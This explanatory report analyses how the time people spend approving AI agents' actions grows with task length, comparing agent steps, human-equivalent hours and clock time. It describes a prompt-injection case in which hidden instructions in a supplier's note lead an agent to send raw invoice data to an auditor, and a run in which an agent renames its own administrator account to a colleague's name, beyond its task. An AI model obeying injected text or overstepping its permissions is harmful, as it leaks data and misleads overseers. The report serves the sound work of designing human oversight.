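# Measuring how approval costs grow in AI agent tasks: agent steps, human-equivalent hours or wall-clock time

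## What approval gates cost, and why the unit of task length matters

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Many agents have approval gates, which are points where the agent must stop and wait for a person to allow, refuse or change its next action. Gates exist because a wrong action can do irreversible damage. However, a person has to spend time reading each request, and the agent sits idle until the answer comes.

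This cost grows as agents take on longer tasks, but how fast it grows depends on how task length is measured. Length can mean the number of actions the agent takes, the hours a skilled person would need, or the minutes that pass on the clock. A cost that grows in proportion to one of these measures can easily grow faster than another.

### From tool call to approval gate

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request such as "run this command" or "open this file". The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. This repeats until the job is finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, calls this software an agentic harness. The harness also runs the approval gates. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces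 the permission rules, so telling the model to be careful or careless changes what it attempts but not what the rules allow.

Users can choose how often Claude Code stops to ask for approval. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and simple file commands without asking. Plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. In auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Approval gates remain in Manual mode, for tools that a user's or an organisation's rules single out, and for a few actions that no mode approves automatically. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes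 changes to production systems themselves.

The number of approval gates in the same task depends on the permission settings. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. Under the documented rules, Manual mode puts three gates in that sequence, one before each test run and one before the edit. Accept-edits mode leaves two, as does Manual mode if the user answers the first prompt with "yes, and don't ask again". Auto mode would normally leave none. The work is the same in every case, but it can be counted as six steps, or as five tool calls if the error output comes back with the test run.

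Other designs don't ask a person to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), by Huang and Zhou, describes the common pattern, in which rules allow or block some actions and a person decides the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also lists products and prototypes that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on a whole plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes approving actions from reviewing the finished code, because an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in that code.

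### The parts of gated cost

Gated cost is whatever approval gates add to a task. It depends first on the number of gates, *n*. Each gate *i* then takes up to three stretches of time:

- *w*, the wait between the prompt's appearance and the moment somebody looks at it
- *r*, the time that person spends reading and judging, up to the answer
- *b*, the time the person then needs to get back into the task that the prompt interrupted

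If the reviewer first has to work out what the agent was doing, that effort belongs in *r*, because the agent is still waiting. Two different sums follow:

$$\text{attention cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i + b_i) \qquad\qquad \text{delay cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i + r_i)$$

Attention cost is the number of minutes a person spends on the gates, and delay cost is the number of minutes by which the gates postpone the end of the task. Only the time spent reading and judging counts toward both. The delay sum is accurate only if all work stops at each gate, so it overstates the delay when several agents run in parallel or two prompts wait at once. Neither sum includes the time added or saved after a refusal, which can send the agent on a longer route or save it from a useless one.

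In an invented example, an agent works for 30 minutes on a job that would take a skilled person four hours. It makes 120 tool calls, and 24 of them hit a gate. Each time, 60 seconds pass before the person looks at the request, and they then spend 30 seconds reading and judging it. With *b* set to zero, the attention cost is 24 × 30 seconds, or 12 minutes, and the delay cost is 24 × 90 seconds, or 36 minutes.

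Either cost can easily rise without the other. If the reviewer goes to lunch and the last prompt waits an extra hour, delay cost rises to 96 minutes and attention cost stays at 12. If instead every prompt interrupts other work and the reviewer needs two minutes to recover, attention cost rises to 60 minutes and delay cost stays at 36. A louder notification would probably shorten the delay but might well raise the attention cost, so the cost of approvals is not a single number that an interface can simply reduce.

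No published study appears to fit gated cost against all three measures of task length, or even to record all of its parts on the same runs. The best-measured part is *r*. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier actions, so the 30 seconds in the invented example are reasonable. Reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 32.5% with the log, so a low attention cost can mean that little reviewing took place. The volunteers had nothing else to do during the session, so the study doesn't measure *w* or *b*.

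Data from real use cover many more decisions but provide less information about how long each review takes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people treat the two kinds of gate very differently, though approval rates don't measure the time spent reviewing.

The closest figures on approval waits come from *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent over 24 hours. In the median session, the model and its tools were active for only 20% of the session's lifetime, and most idle stretches lasted between one and ten minutes. Those stretches include approval waits, waits for results from a subagent (a helper agent started by the main one) and pauses before the user's next instruction, and the share due to approval gates is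 unknown.

Interviews help explain why a prompt might sit unread. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven switched to another work task while the agent ran, and one participant said a run could take "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten also said they often watched the agent to catch its mistakes. Watching can bring *w* close to zero, but the sum above leaves out the attention it takes, because those minutes aren't tied to a particular gate.

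The time it takes to return to the task is the least certain part and could be the largest. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after on-screen interruptions during bug fixes, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. These figures concern interruptions to programmers in general, not approval prompts. At ten minutes per gate, the reviewer of the invented run would spend four hours recovering, as long as a skilled person would need for the entire job. The reviewer could hardly recover after every gate, since the prompts are on average only 75 seconds of agent work apart, so one recovery would have to cover several prompts. Still, even a modest *b* would be much larger than *r*.

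Theory tends to ignore these differences. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models the expected operating cost of a case as a base cost for every decision plus a fixed surcharge for each decision sent to a person. The cost of gating is then proportional to the number of gates by definition. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the surcharge stays fixed. All requests draw on the same limited attention, so a reviewer may read the fortieth prompt of the day differently from the first.

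### Three units of length

The first unit is the agent step, which is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. Logs record steps automatically, although studies define a step differently. A narrower count includes only consequential actions, which change something outside the agent's workspace or are hard to undo.

Human-equivalent hours are the time a skilled person would need to do the task without AI. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation METR estimates this time for each of its test tasks and uses it to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that these hours describe how demanding a task is, not how long a model runs.

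Clock time can be measured as active runtime, which counts only the time the agent is working, or as elapsed time, which also includes waits for people. The invented run has 30 minutes of active runtime and 36 minutes of delay, so its elapsed time is 66 minutes. Active runtime is the safer measure because plotting delay against elapsed time puts the delay on both axes, which creates a relationship even if the task has nothing to do with the delay.

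Each of these measures can describe either a task's required length, which is the least work it needs, or its realised length, which is the work a particular run took, including retries and detours. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define required length as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a required length of eight actions, however many attempts a given agent makes.

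Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. One run they describe took 98 actions and 22 minutes. The agent had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository, but it sent the question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The only changes it made outside itself were renaming an account and sending that message.

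This distinction affects how much work approval gates create. If one call in five is gated, as in the invented run, an agent that completes a task in twenty calls triggers four gates, and one that takes eighty calls on the same task triggers sixteen. The reviewer does four times the work in the second case, although the work per step is the same. Human-equivalent hours are closer to required length because the estimate doesn't use any agent's run. Step counts and runtimes taken from logs measure realised length, so they include the agent's inefficiency.

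### What makes a unit stable

A growth pattern is the shape of the curve that relates gated cost to task length. A simple family of such curves is

$$C = k L^{p}$$

where *C* is gated cost, *L* is task length in the chosen unit, and *k* and *p* are constants. If *p* is 1, cost is proportional to length. If *p* is above 1, cost grows faster than the task.

A unit is stable when the same curve, with the same constants, predicts gated cost for new tasks and new models. If only the curve's shape holds and every new model needs its own *k*, the curve summarises past runs well enough but can't be used to set a budget for the next one.

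The invented run's 12 minutes of attention work out to 6 seconds per step, 3 minutes per human-equivalent hour, or 24 seconds per minute of active runtime. All three rates are correct, and one run gives no reason to prefer any of them, but they change by different amounts when the model or the task changes. The table varies the model or the task while keeping reading time at 30 seconds per gate. All its figures are invented.

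| Run | Tool calls | Gates | Attention cost | Per step | Per human-equivalent hour | Per minute of active runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4 human-equivalent hours, 30 minutes active | 120 | 24 | 12 min | 6 s | 3 min | 24 s |
| Same task, faster model: 15 minutes active | 120 | 24 | 12 min | 6 s | 3 min | 48 s |
| Same task, model that opens fewer files: 15 minutes active | 60 | 24 | 12 min | 12 s | 3 min | 48 s |
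| Longer task with more retries: 8 human-equivalent hours, 90 minutes active | 360 | 72 | 36 min | 6 s | 4.5 min | 24 s |

Each unit gives a misleading approval rate in some cases. A faster model can double the rate per minute even though the reviewer does the same work. A model that opens fewer files can double the rate per step, because reading a file needs no approval in Manual mode and the number of calls that do need approval stays the same. The rate per human-equivalent hour is misleading for the longer task.

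Comparing the first row with the last also shows how the choice of unit can produce a finding about growth. When length is measured in steps, attention cost is proportional to length, so *p* equals 1. When length is measured in human-equivalent hours, it doubles while attention cost triples, so *p* is about 1.6. A chart in hours would therefore suggest that oversight becomes steadily harder to sustain as tasks get longer, while a chart of the same two runs in steps would show no such trend.

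Delay cost depends largely on where the reviewer is and what else they are doing, which none of the three units measures. If every gate involved a 60-second wait, the total delay would be 36 minutes in the first three rows and 108 in the last, so delay cost would follow the number of gates, as attention cost does.

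## The case for counting agent steps, or only the steps that matter

Approval rules apply to actions. When an agent tries to run a command or send a message, the harness checks that tool call against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. The check doesn't depend on how many hours a skilled person would need for the whole task, or on how long the agent has been working. The strongest argument for measuring length in agent steps is that any step can trigger an approval request, so a run with more steps has more chances to stop for one.

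Steps are also easy to count. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can log the call, whether it needed approval and what the person answered. To measure human-equivalent hours, somebody has to do the task or estimate how long it would take.

The argument is weaker for agents that ask about more than one call at a time, because steps are the natural unit only when each call needs its own approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares what different systems ask people to approve. The interrupt function in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, works per tool call, as does ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services. The research prototype IsolateGPT bundles related operations into one request to reduce the number of prompts. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan or at a checkpoint, so ten steps or a hundred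 may need only one approval.

### A cost model built on steps

The simplest model of attention cost multiplies three numbers:

$$A = s \times g \times m$$

Here *A* is the minutes of human attention a run requires, *s* is the number of agent steps, *g* is the share of steps that hit a gate, and *m* is the average number of minutes a person spends per gate, including any time to get back into the task. The invented run from the previous section had 120 steps, with one in five of them gated and half a minute spent per gate, so *A* is 12 minutes.

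Attention cost grows linearly with *s* only if *g* and *m* stay the same as tasks get longer, or if their changes cancel out, and neither is safe to assume.

The nearest evidence on *g* comes from Anthropic, which found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Its researchers suggest that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. These percentages aren't values of *g*, because involvement is a broader category than approval, and because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Still, if *g* fell by the same proportion while the number of steps grew tenfold, the number of gates would grow 7.7-fold, so approval cost would rise more slowly than task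 length.

A change in *m* could easily have the opposite effect. Suppose the reviewer of the invented run needs 30 seconds per request, plus one second for every earlier step they have to look through. If they only catch up on the steps since the last gate, each request takes 35 seconds. Review then takes 14 minutes for this run and 28 for one twice as long. Review time grows faster than it would without the catching up, but still in proportion to the run's length. If they go back to the beginning every time, review takes 37 minutes for the first run and 122 for the longer one, so doubling the length more than triples the review time.

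The most similar published model is by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025). *When Should Users Check?* calculates when an agent should stop and ask the user whether its work is correct so far. The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result was wrong, participants typically went through the history from the start, found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of being correct to each agent step, and it assumes that one mistake invalidates every step after it.

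Checking an agent's work after every step keeps repairs short but requires a confirmation each time. A single check at the end makes a long repair likely, because at 95% accuracy per step a 20-step run is entirely correct just 36% of the time. One algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

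In this model, the share of steps to check depends on the agent's accuracy and on how long checks and repairs take, rather than being fixed in advance. If those are the same at every step, the best spacing should also stay about the same throughout a long run, and cost is again roughly proportional to steps. Zhou and colleagues also let checking time vary with the number of steps since the last checkpoint, which is the complication in the example above. However, their checkpoints are for finding mistakes, so the system can put them wherever they take the least time, whereas an approval gate has to come before the action it controls.

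### A million steps of the same kind

Step counts work best when the steps are much alike. The clearest case is an experiment by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment needed 1,048,575 moves.

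Models that tried to write out the whole solution at once did well up to five or six disks and then failed. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Since no call had to process the rest of the history, the last move was no harder than the first.

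A single wrong move would still ruin the solution, so the system put every move to a vote. It sampled answers from the model until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, *d*. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong. Let *q* be the chance that one sample is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong samples agree with each other. The chance that the correct move wins is then

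$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{d}}$$

If *q* is 99%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. All *s* moves have to be right, so the chance of a perfect solution is *P* to the power *s*. To keep that chance the same with ten times as many moves, the error rate per move must fall to about a tenth. Because each extra vote divides the error rate by the same factor, the required lead grows with the logarithm of *s*. For a 95% chance of a perfect solution at *q* = 99%, the required lead is three votes for a thousand moves, four for a million and six for a billion.

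The total number of model calls is about *s* × *d* / (2*q* − 1). Because *d* grows as ln *s*, computing cost grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than in proportion to *s*. Between a thousand and a million steps, the cost per step in this example rises by about 70%, ignoring the rounding to whole votes. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.08 in the formula *C* = *kL<sup>p</sup>*. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so the time needed grows only in proportion to *s*.

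The real run matched the theory's predictions. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The vast majority of moves were settled within the first three rounds of voting, though one took 18.

This result strongly supports steps as a unit, but the task was unusually suited to counting them. Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given, and the model's error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. They describe the steps as relatively uniform. Most office and programming tasks have an unknown number of steps and steps of different types, and they leave both cases to future work. Even in this task, the count depends on whether a step is a move or a model call, since a million moves took more than three million calls.

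The experiment had no approval gates, and its costs were for computing rather than for a person's attention, but the link between task length and the standard of safety carries over to approvals. If *m* is fixed in the simple model, every request gets the same scrutiny, so the chance that at least one harmful action gets through rises with the number of requests. To keep the risk the same for a long task as for a short one, an organisation has to examine each request more carefully, and cost then grows faster than the number of steps.

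Adding reviewers might not achieve this. Voting helps only if each voter is right more than half the time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. A panel of such reviewers, voting independently on requests of equal difficulty, would approve unsafe actions more often than a single reviewer. When reviewers saw the full log, they approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, so voting should help.

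Other researchers have used steps to measure what models can do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to add up. Each word counted as one step. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the method is still useful because it lets researchers set the exact length of the task.

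They also derived how far a model should get if every step has the same accuracy *q* and no mistake can be repaired. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the manageable task ten times longer, so a model may routinely complete tasks with far more steps than its predecessor could handle.

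In practice, accuracy didn't stay the same. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the conversation history, and models then made more mistakes of their own. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. An agent that does have it would make more errors and retries later in a run, and would probably reach more gates for the same amount of useful work. So steps can differ in how much approval they require even when the task repeats the same operation.

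### Counting only consequential actions

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median time with a conventional prompt was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, a person approving every move in the million-step Hanoi experiment would have needed about 4,750 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. None of those moves affected anything outside the puzzle, so the task has a length of zero if only consequential actions count.

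The failed run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows how much the choice of what to count matters in an ordinary office task, since the agent took 98 actions but made only two external changes. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner about the repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed it back. It then addressed its question to Alex but sent it to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended.

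At 30 seconds per request, approving all 98 actions would take 49 minutes, more than twice as long as the run. Approving only the two external changes would take one minute. Those two requests would have been useful to review, while the other 96 would have added almost nothing except work. The task didn't call for renaming an account, so a reviewer would have had a good reason to refuse that change. The message named one person in its text but was addressed to another, which a reviewer could have noticed if the prompt displayed both. Either refusal would have come before the long wait.

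Wang and colleagues conclude from this run that no single step count defines a long task, and that the two external changes are what matter. That is right for judging the damage, and probably for estimating approval cost too. But the number of consequential actions is a poor measure of how much work a task involves. Claude annotated a separate set of 95 failed runs for the same paper, and 92 of them had no action that touched a shared or third-party system. The runs came from question answering and programming in sandboxes (closed test environments). Counting only consequential actions would give nearly all of these runs a length of zero, so it can't be used to separate hard benchmark tasks from easy ones.

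Real deployments also seem to contain few such actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invented run of 120 calls would contain about one irreversible action, and requiring approval only for that action would reduce the time spent on approvals from 12 minutes to about 30 seconds.

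The 0.8% figure needs some care:

- Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.
- Some of the actions may have taken place in tests or simulations, where nothing irreversible happened.
- The sample consists of individual calls, so agents that make many calls, such as those that edit code repeatedly, count for more than agents that finish in a few.
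- Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo.

The figure is therefore an average over one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, heavily weighted towards programming. An agent that pays invoices could have a far higher share. The figure also leaves out external changes that somebody could reverse, which still count as consequential actions.

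Approval systems can put this distinction into their rules. In the design that Huang and Zhou describe, deny rules come first, then allow rules, and a person decides whatever is left. This order prevents a broad allow rule from permitting something that a deny rule forbids, and an action that nobody thought of goes to a person rather than running automatically.

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The table applies this scheme to invented examples.

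| | Small damage if wrong | Large damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Allow: create a draft document | Ask: take a public website offline |
| **Hard to undo** | Ask: email a colleague | Deny: delete the only copy of a customer database |

Under rules like these, only the actions in the two "ask" cells need counting. The simple model then becomes their number multiplied by *m*, although counting only gated actions is close to counting the gates themselves. Finer categories would spare people some needless prompts, but Huang and Zhou warn that a very fine classification is itself a burden to maintain.

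Some products decide when to ask for approval without rules that a person can read in advance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Microsoft's Agent Framework can have an agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The same email could then trigger a gate with one model but not with another. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and looked at commercial agents. They found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails. For such products, the number of consequential actions may be a poor guide to how often a person has to step in.

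### Fixing the classification before the run

The main objection to this count is that consequence is a matter of judgement and depends on the setting. Deleting a file matters much less if there is a backup. Even experts label the same action differently. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, but it falls into a milder category in the scheme in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), because the sender can follow it with a correction. Two teams could therefore study the same log and report different lengths.

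The best reply is that the judgement doesn't have to happen during the run, or after someone has seen the result. A team can label the available actions in advance and apply the same labels to every model it tests. Zhai and colleagues developed such a scheme to study what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. It has four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
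- **Reversible** actions have an exact opposite, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact opposite, but something can make up for them, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions have no acceptable remedy, such as a settled payment.

They use these labels to calculate a reversibility ratio, ρ, the share of a task's available tools that belong to the first two classes. The ratio is known before the agent starts. They state that a run of *n* actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) × *n* compensable or irreversible ones on average. This looks like the estimate needed to budget for approvals, since it turns a list of tools into an expected number of gates.

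The labels are more reliable than that calculation, because the ratio counts tools and an agent doesn't use all its tools equally often. Suppose an agent has ten tools, of which only the email tool is compensable or irreversible. The formula predicts at least ten such actions in a run of 100, but an agent that reads 99 files and sends one email takes only one. Zhai and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that such actions are typically far fewer than the total. So a team can decide in advance what will count as consequential, but it has to look at the task or at earlier runs to predict how many such actions the task will need.

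Labels also need to be specific enough. Per-call approval systems often attach their rules to the tool rather than to the literal command. This works for a tool that only sends email, but a tool that runs shell commands can list a folder or erase it, so a single label will either create many pointless gates or miss the dangerous cases. A team can avoid most of this by labeling types of command and recording facts such as whether a backup exists. If people still disagree about a label, they can recount the same log under both versions and see how much the result changes.

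A harder problem is that the harm may not be visible in the action that needs approval. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it. The request doesn't reveal the violation, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal.

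Counting consequential actions still works here, because sending the file is an external change and triggers a gate whatever the file contains. But the reviewer lacks the history. Hossain and colleagues built an interface that shows the user's original restriction and states where the attachment came from. With it, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, about twice as long as with a conventional prompt. Reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, fewer than with the conventional prompt or the full chronological log, although the difference from the log could be due to chance.

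Allow rules leave a different gap. If a rule allows every payment under $50, an agent can make twenty such payments without asking, and its user might have refused the total. A limit on the running total, which the team can also set before the run, would close this gap.

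## The case for human-equivalent hours

Even when a team labels in advance which actions are consequential, the number of those actions depends partly on the agent, because one agent may send a single email where another sends five. Human-equivalent hours depend on the task rather than the agent, so they stay the same when a new model comes out.

A fixed task length makes it easier to see whether a new model needs less supervision. Suppose a better agent does the invented run's four-hour job in 40 calls instead of 120, with eight gates instead of 24, so the reviewer spends four minutes on them instead of 12. Review time per human-equivalent hour falls from three minutes to one. Review time per step is still six seconds, because steps and gates fell by the same proportion, so a chart in steps would show no improvement.

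Human-equivalent hours also allow the time a reviewer spends on approvals to be compared with the labour the agent replaces. Both are human time, so one can be divided by the other. In the original run, the reviewer spent 12 minutes on a task that would take a person 240, or 5%. At 100%, the reviewer might as well do the task alone. Steps and runtimes don't provide a comparable limit.

If attention cost follows *C* = *kL<sup>p</sup>*, with both cost and length in hours, the fraction is

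$$\frac{C}{L} = kL^{p-1}$$

Approvals take up the same fraction of every task when *p* is 1, but when *p* is above 1, the fraction rises with task length and eventually passes 100%. With the exponent of about 1.6 from the first section's table, the fraction rises from 5% for the four-hour task to 7.5% for the eight-hour one. If that pattern continued, approvals would take as long as the work itself at about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

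This calculation assumes that the agent succeeds. If half the runs fail and produce nothing useful, the reviewer spends 24 minutes for each completed task, and the 5% becomes 10%. A better model might also reduce the burden less than expected. METR warns, in a note on the limits of its method, that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. If each one took 50% longer, halving their number would save only a quarter of the reviewer's time.

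### Timing people on the same tasks

The best-known set of human task times comes from METR's benchmark. METR (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 for version 1.1, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR assigns hours in four steps:

1. It writes instructions for a task and a program that checks whether a solution succeeds. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools.
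2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the task as quickly as they can.
3. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying *n* times together and taking the *n*th root.
4. If it has no usable times, perhaps because nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, it relies on an expert's estimate or on times from its own quality tests.

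*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four attempts per task, and that 29% of the tasks use a value supplied by an expert.

The geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. METR found that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across its tasks.

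These hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack a regular employee's background. An organisation that uses such hours may therefore underestimate how much time approvals take relative to the time its own staff would need for the work. If an employee could do the four-hour job in two hours, the 12 minutes of review would equal 10% of the labour saved.

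METR also restricts what counts as one task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another. For example, each repair to a complex system may reveal a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

The same rule should apply to a cost curve. With the invented exponent of 1.6, ten separate four-hour jobs would take two hours of review in total, while a single 40-hour job would take nearly eight. If a study recorded the ten jobs as one 40-hour task, its curve would greatly understate how much review time long tasks need.

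### From task times to a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR runs each model several times on every task and records each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. In the form given by METR, which simplifies to the formula below, the curve has two adjustable numbers for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

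The first number, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The second, *β*, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the pair that best matches the recorded results and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

For example, a model with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If *β* is 0.5, the horizon is still four hours, but tasks must be as short as 15 minutes for the model to succeed on 80% of them. Real curves are closer to the second case. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

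METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less.

The horizon also doesn't show how much supervision an agent needs. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so the results contain no information about approval gates. METR adds that an agent can't safely be given every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

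An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on most of them. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same model on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. So when an agent fails a task, a reviewer who approves every step of a second attempt may well get another failure.

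Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The earlier suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and METR had marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

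Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR earlier estimated that the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months.

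Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If attention cost were proportional to human-equivalent hours, the review time for the longest tasks that models can handle would also grow tenfold. With the invented exponent of 1.6, it would grow 39-fold. An organisation that gives its agents the longest tasks they can handle could therefore run out of reviewers quickly, unless newer models trigger fewer gates per hour of human work they replace.

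Two tasks with the same number of hours can need very different amounts of supervision. The November update included work that depends on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Only a person could tell that those designs weren't good enough, whereas a program can check whether code passes its tests.

Ordinary work may also be harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations rely on another index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain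 gaps this large. If agents fail and retry more often in real work, benchmarks would underestimate approval costs per hour.

### Estimating hours for work already done

Companies don't time a skilled person on every job they give to an agent, so researchers who want to apply human-equivalent hours to real work have to estimate them afterwards. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR wanted to estimate how much time the agent had saved them, but the same method could supply the task lengths for a study of approvals.

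OpenAI's GPT-4o first shortened the long transcripts by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful results. Its instructions excluded failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced. These exclusions bring the estimate close to required length.

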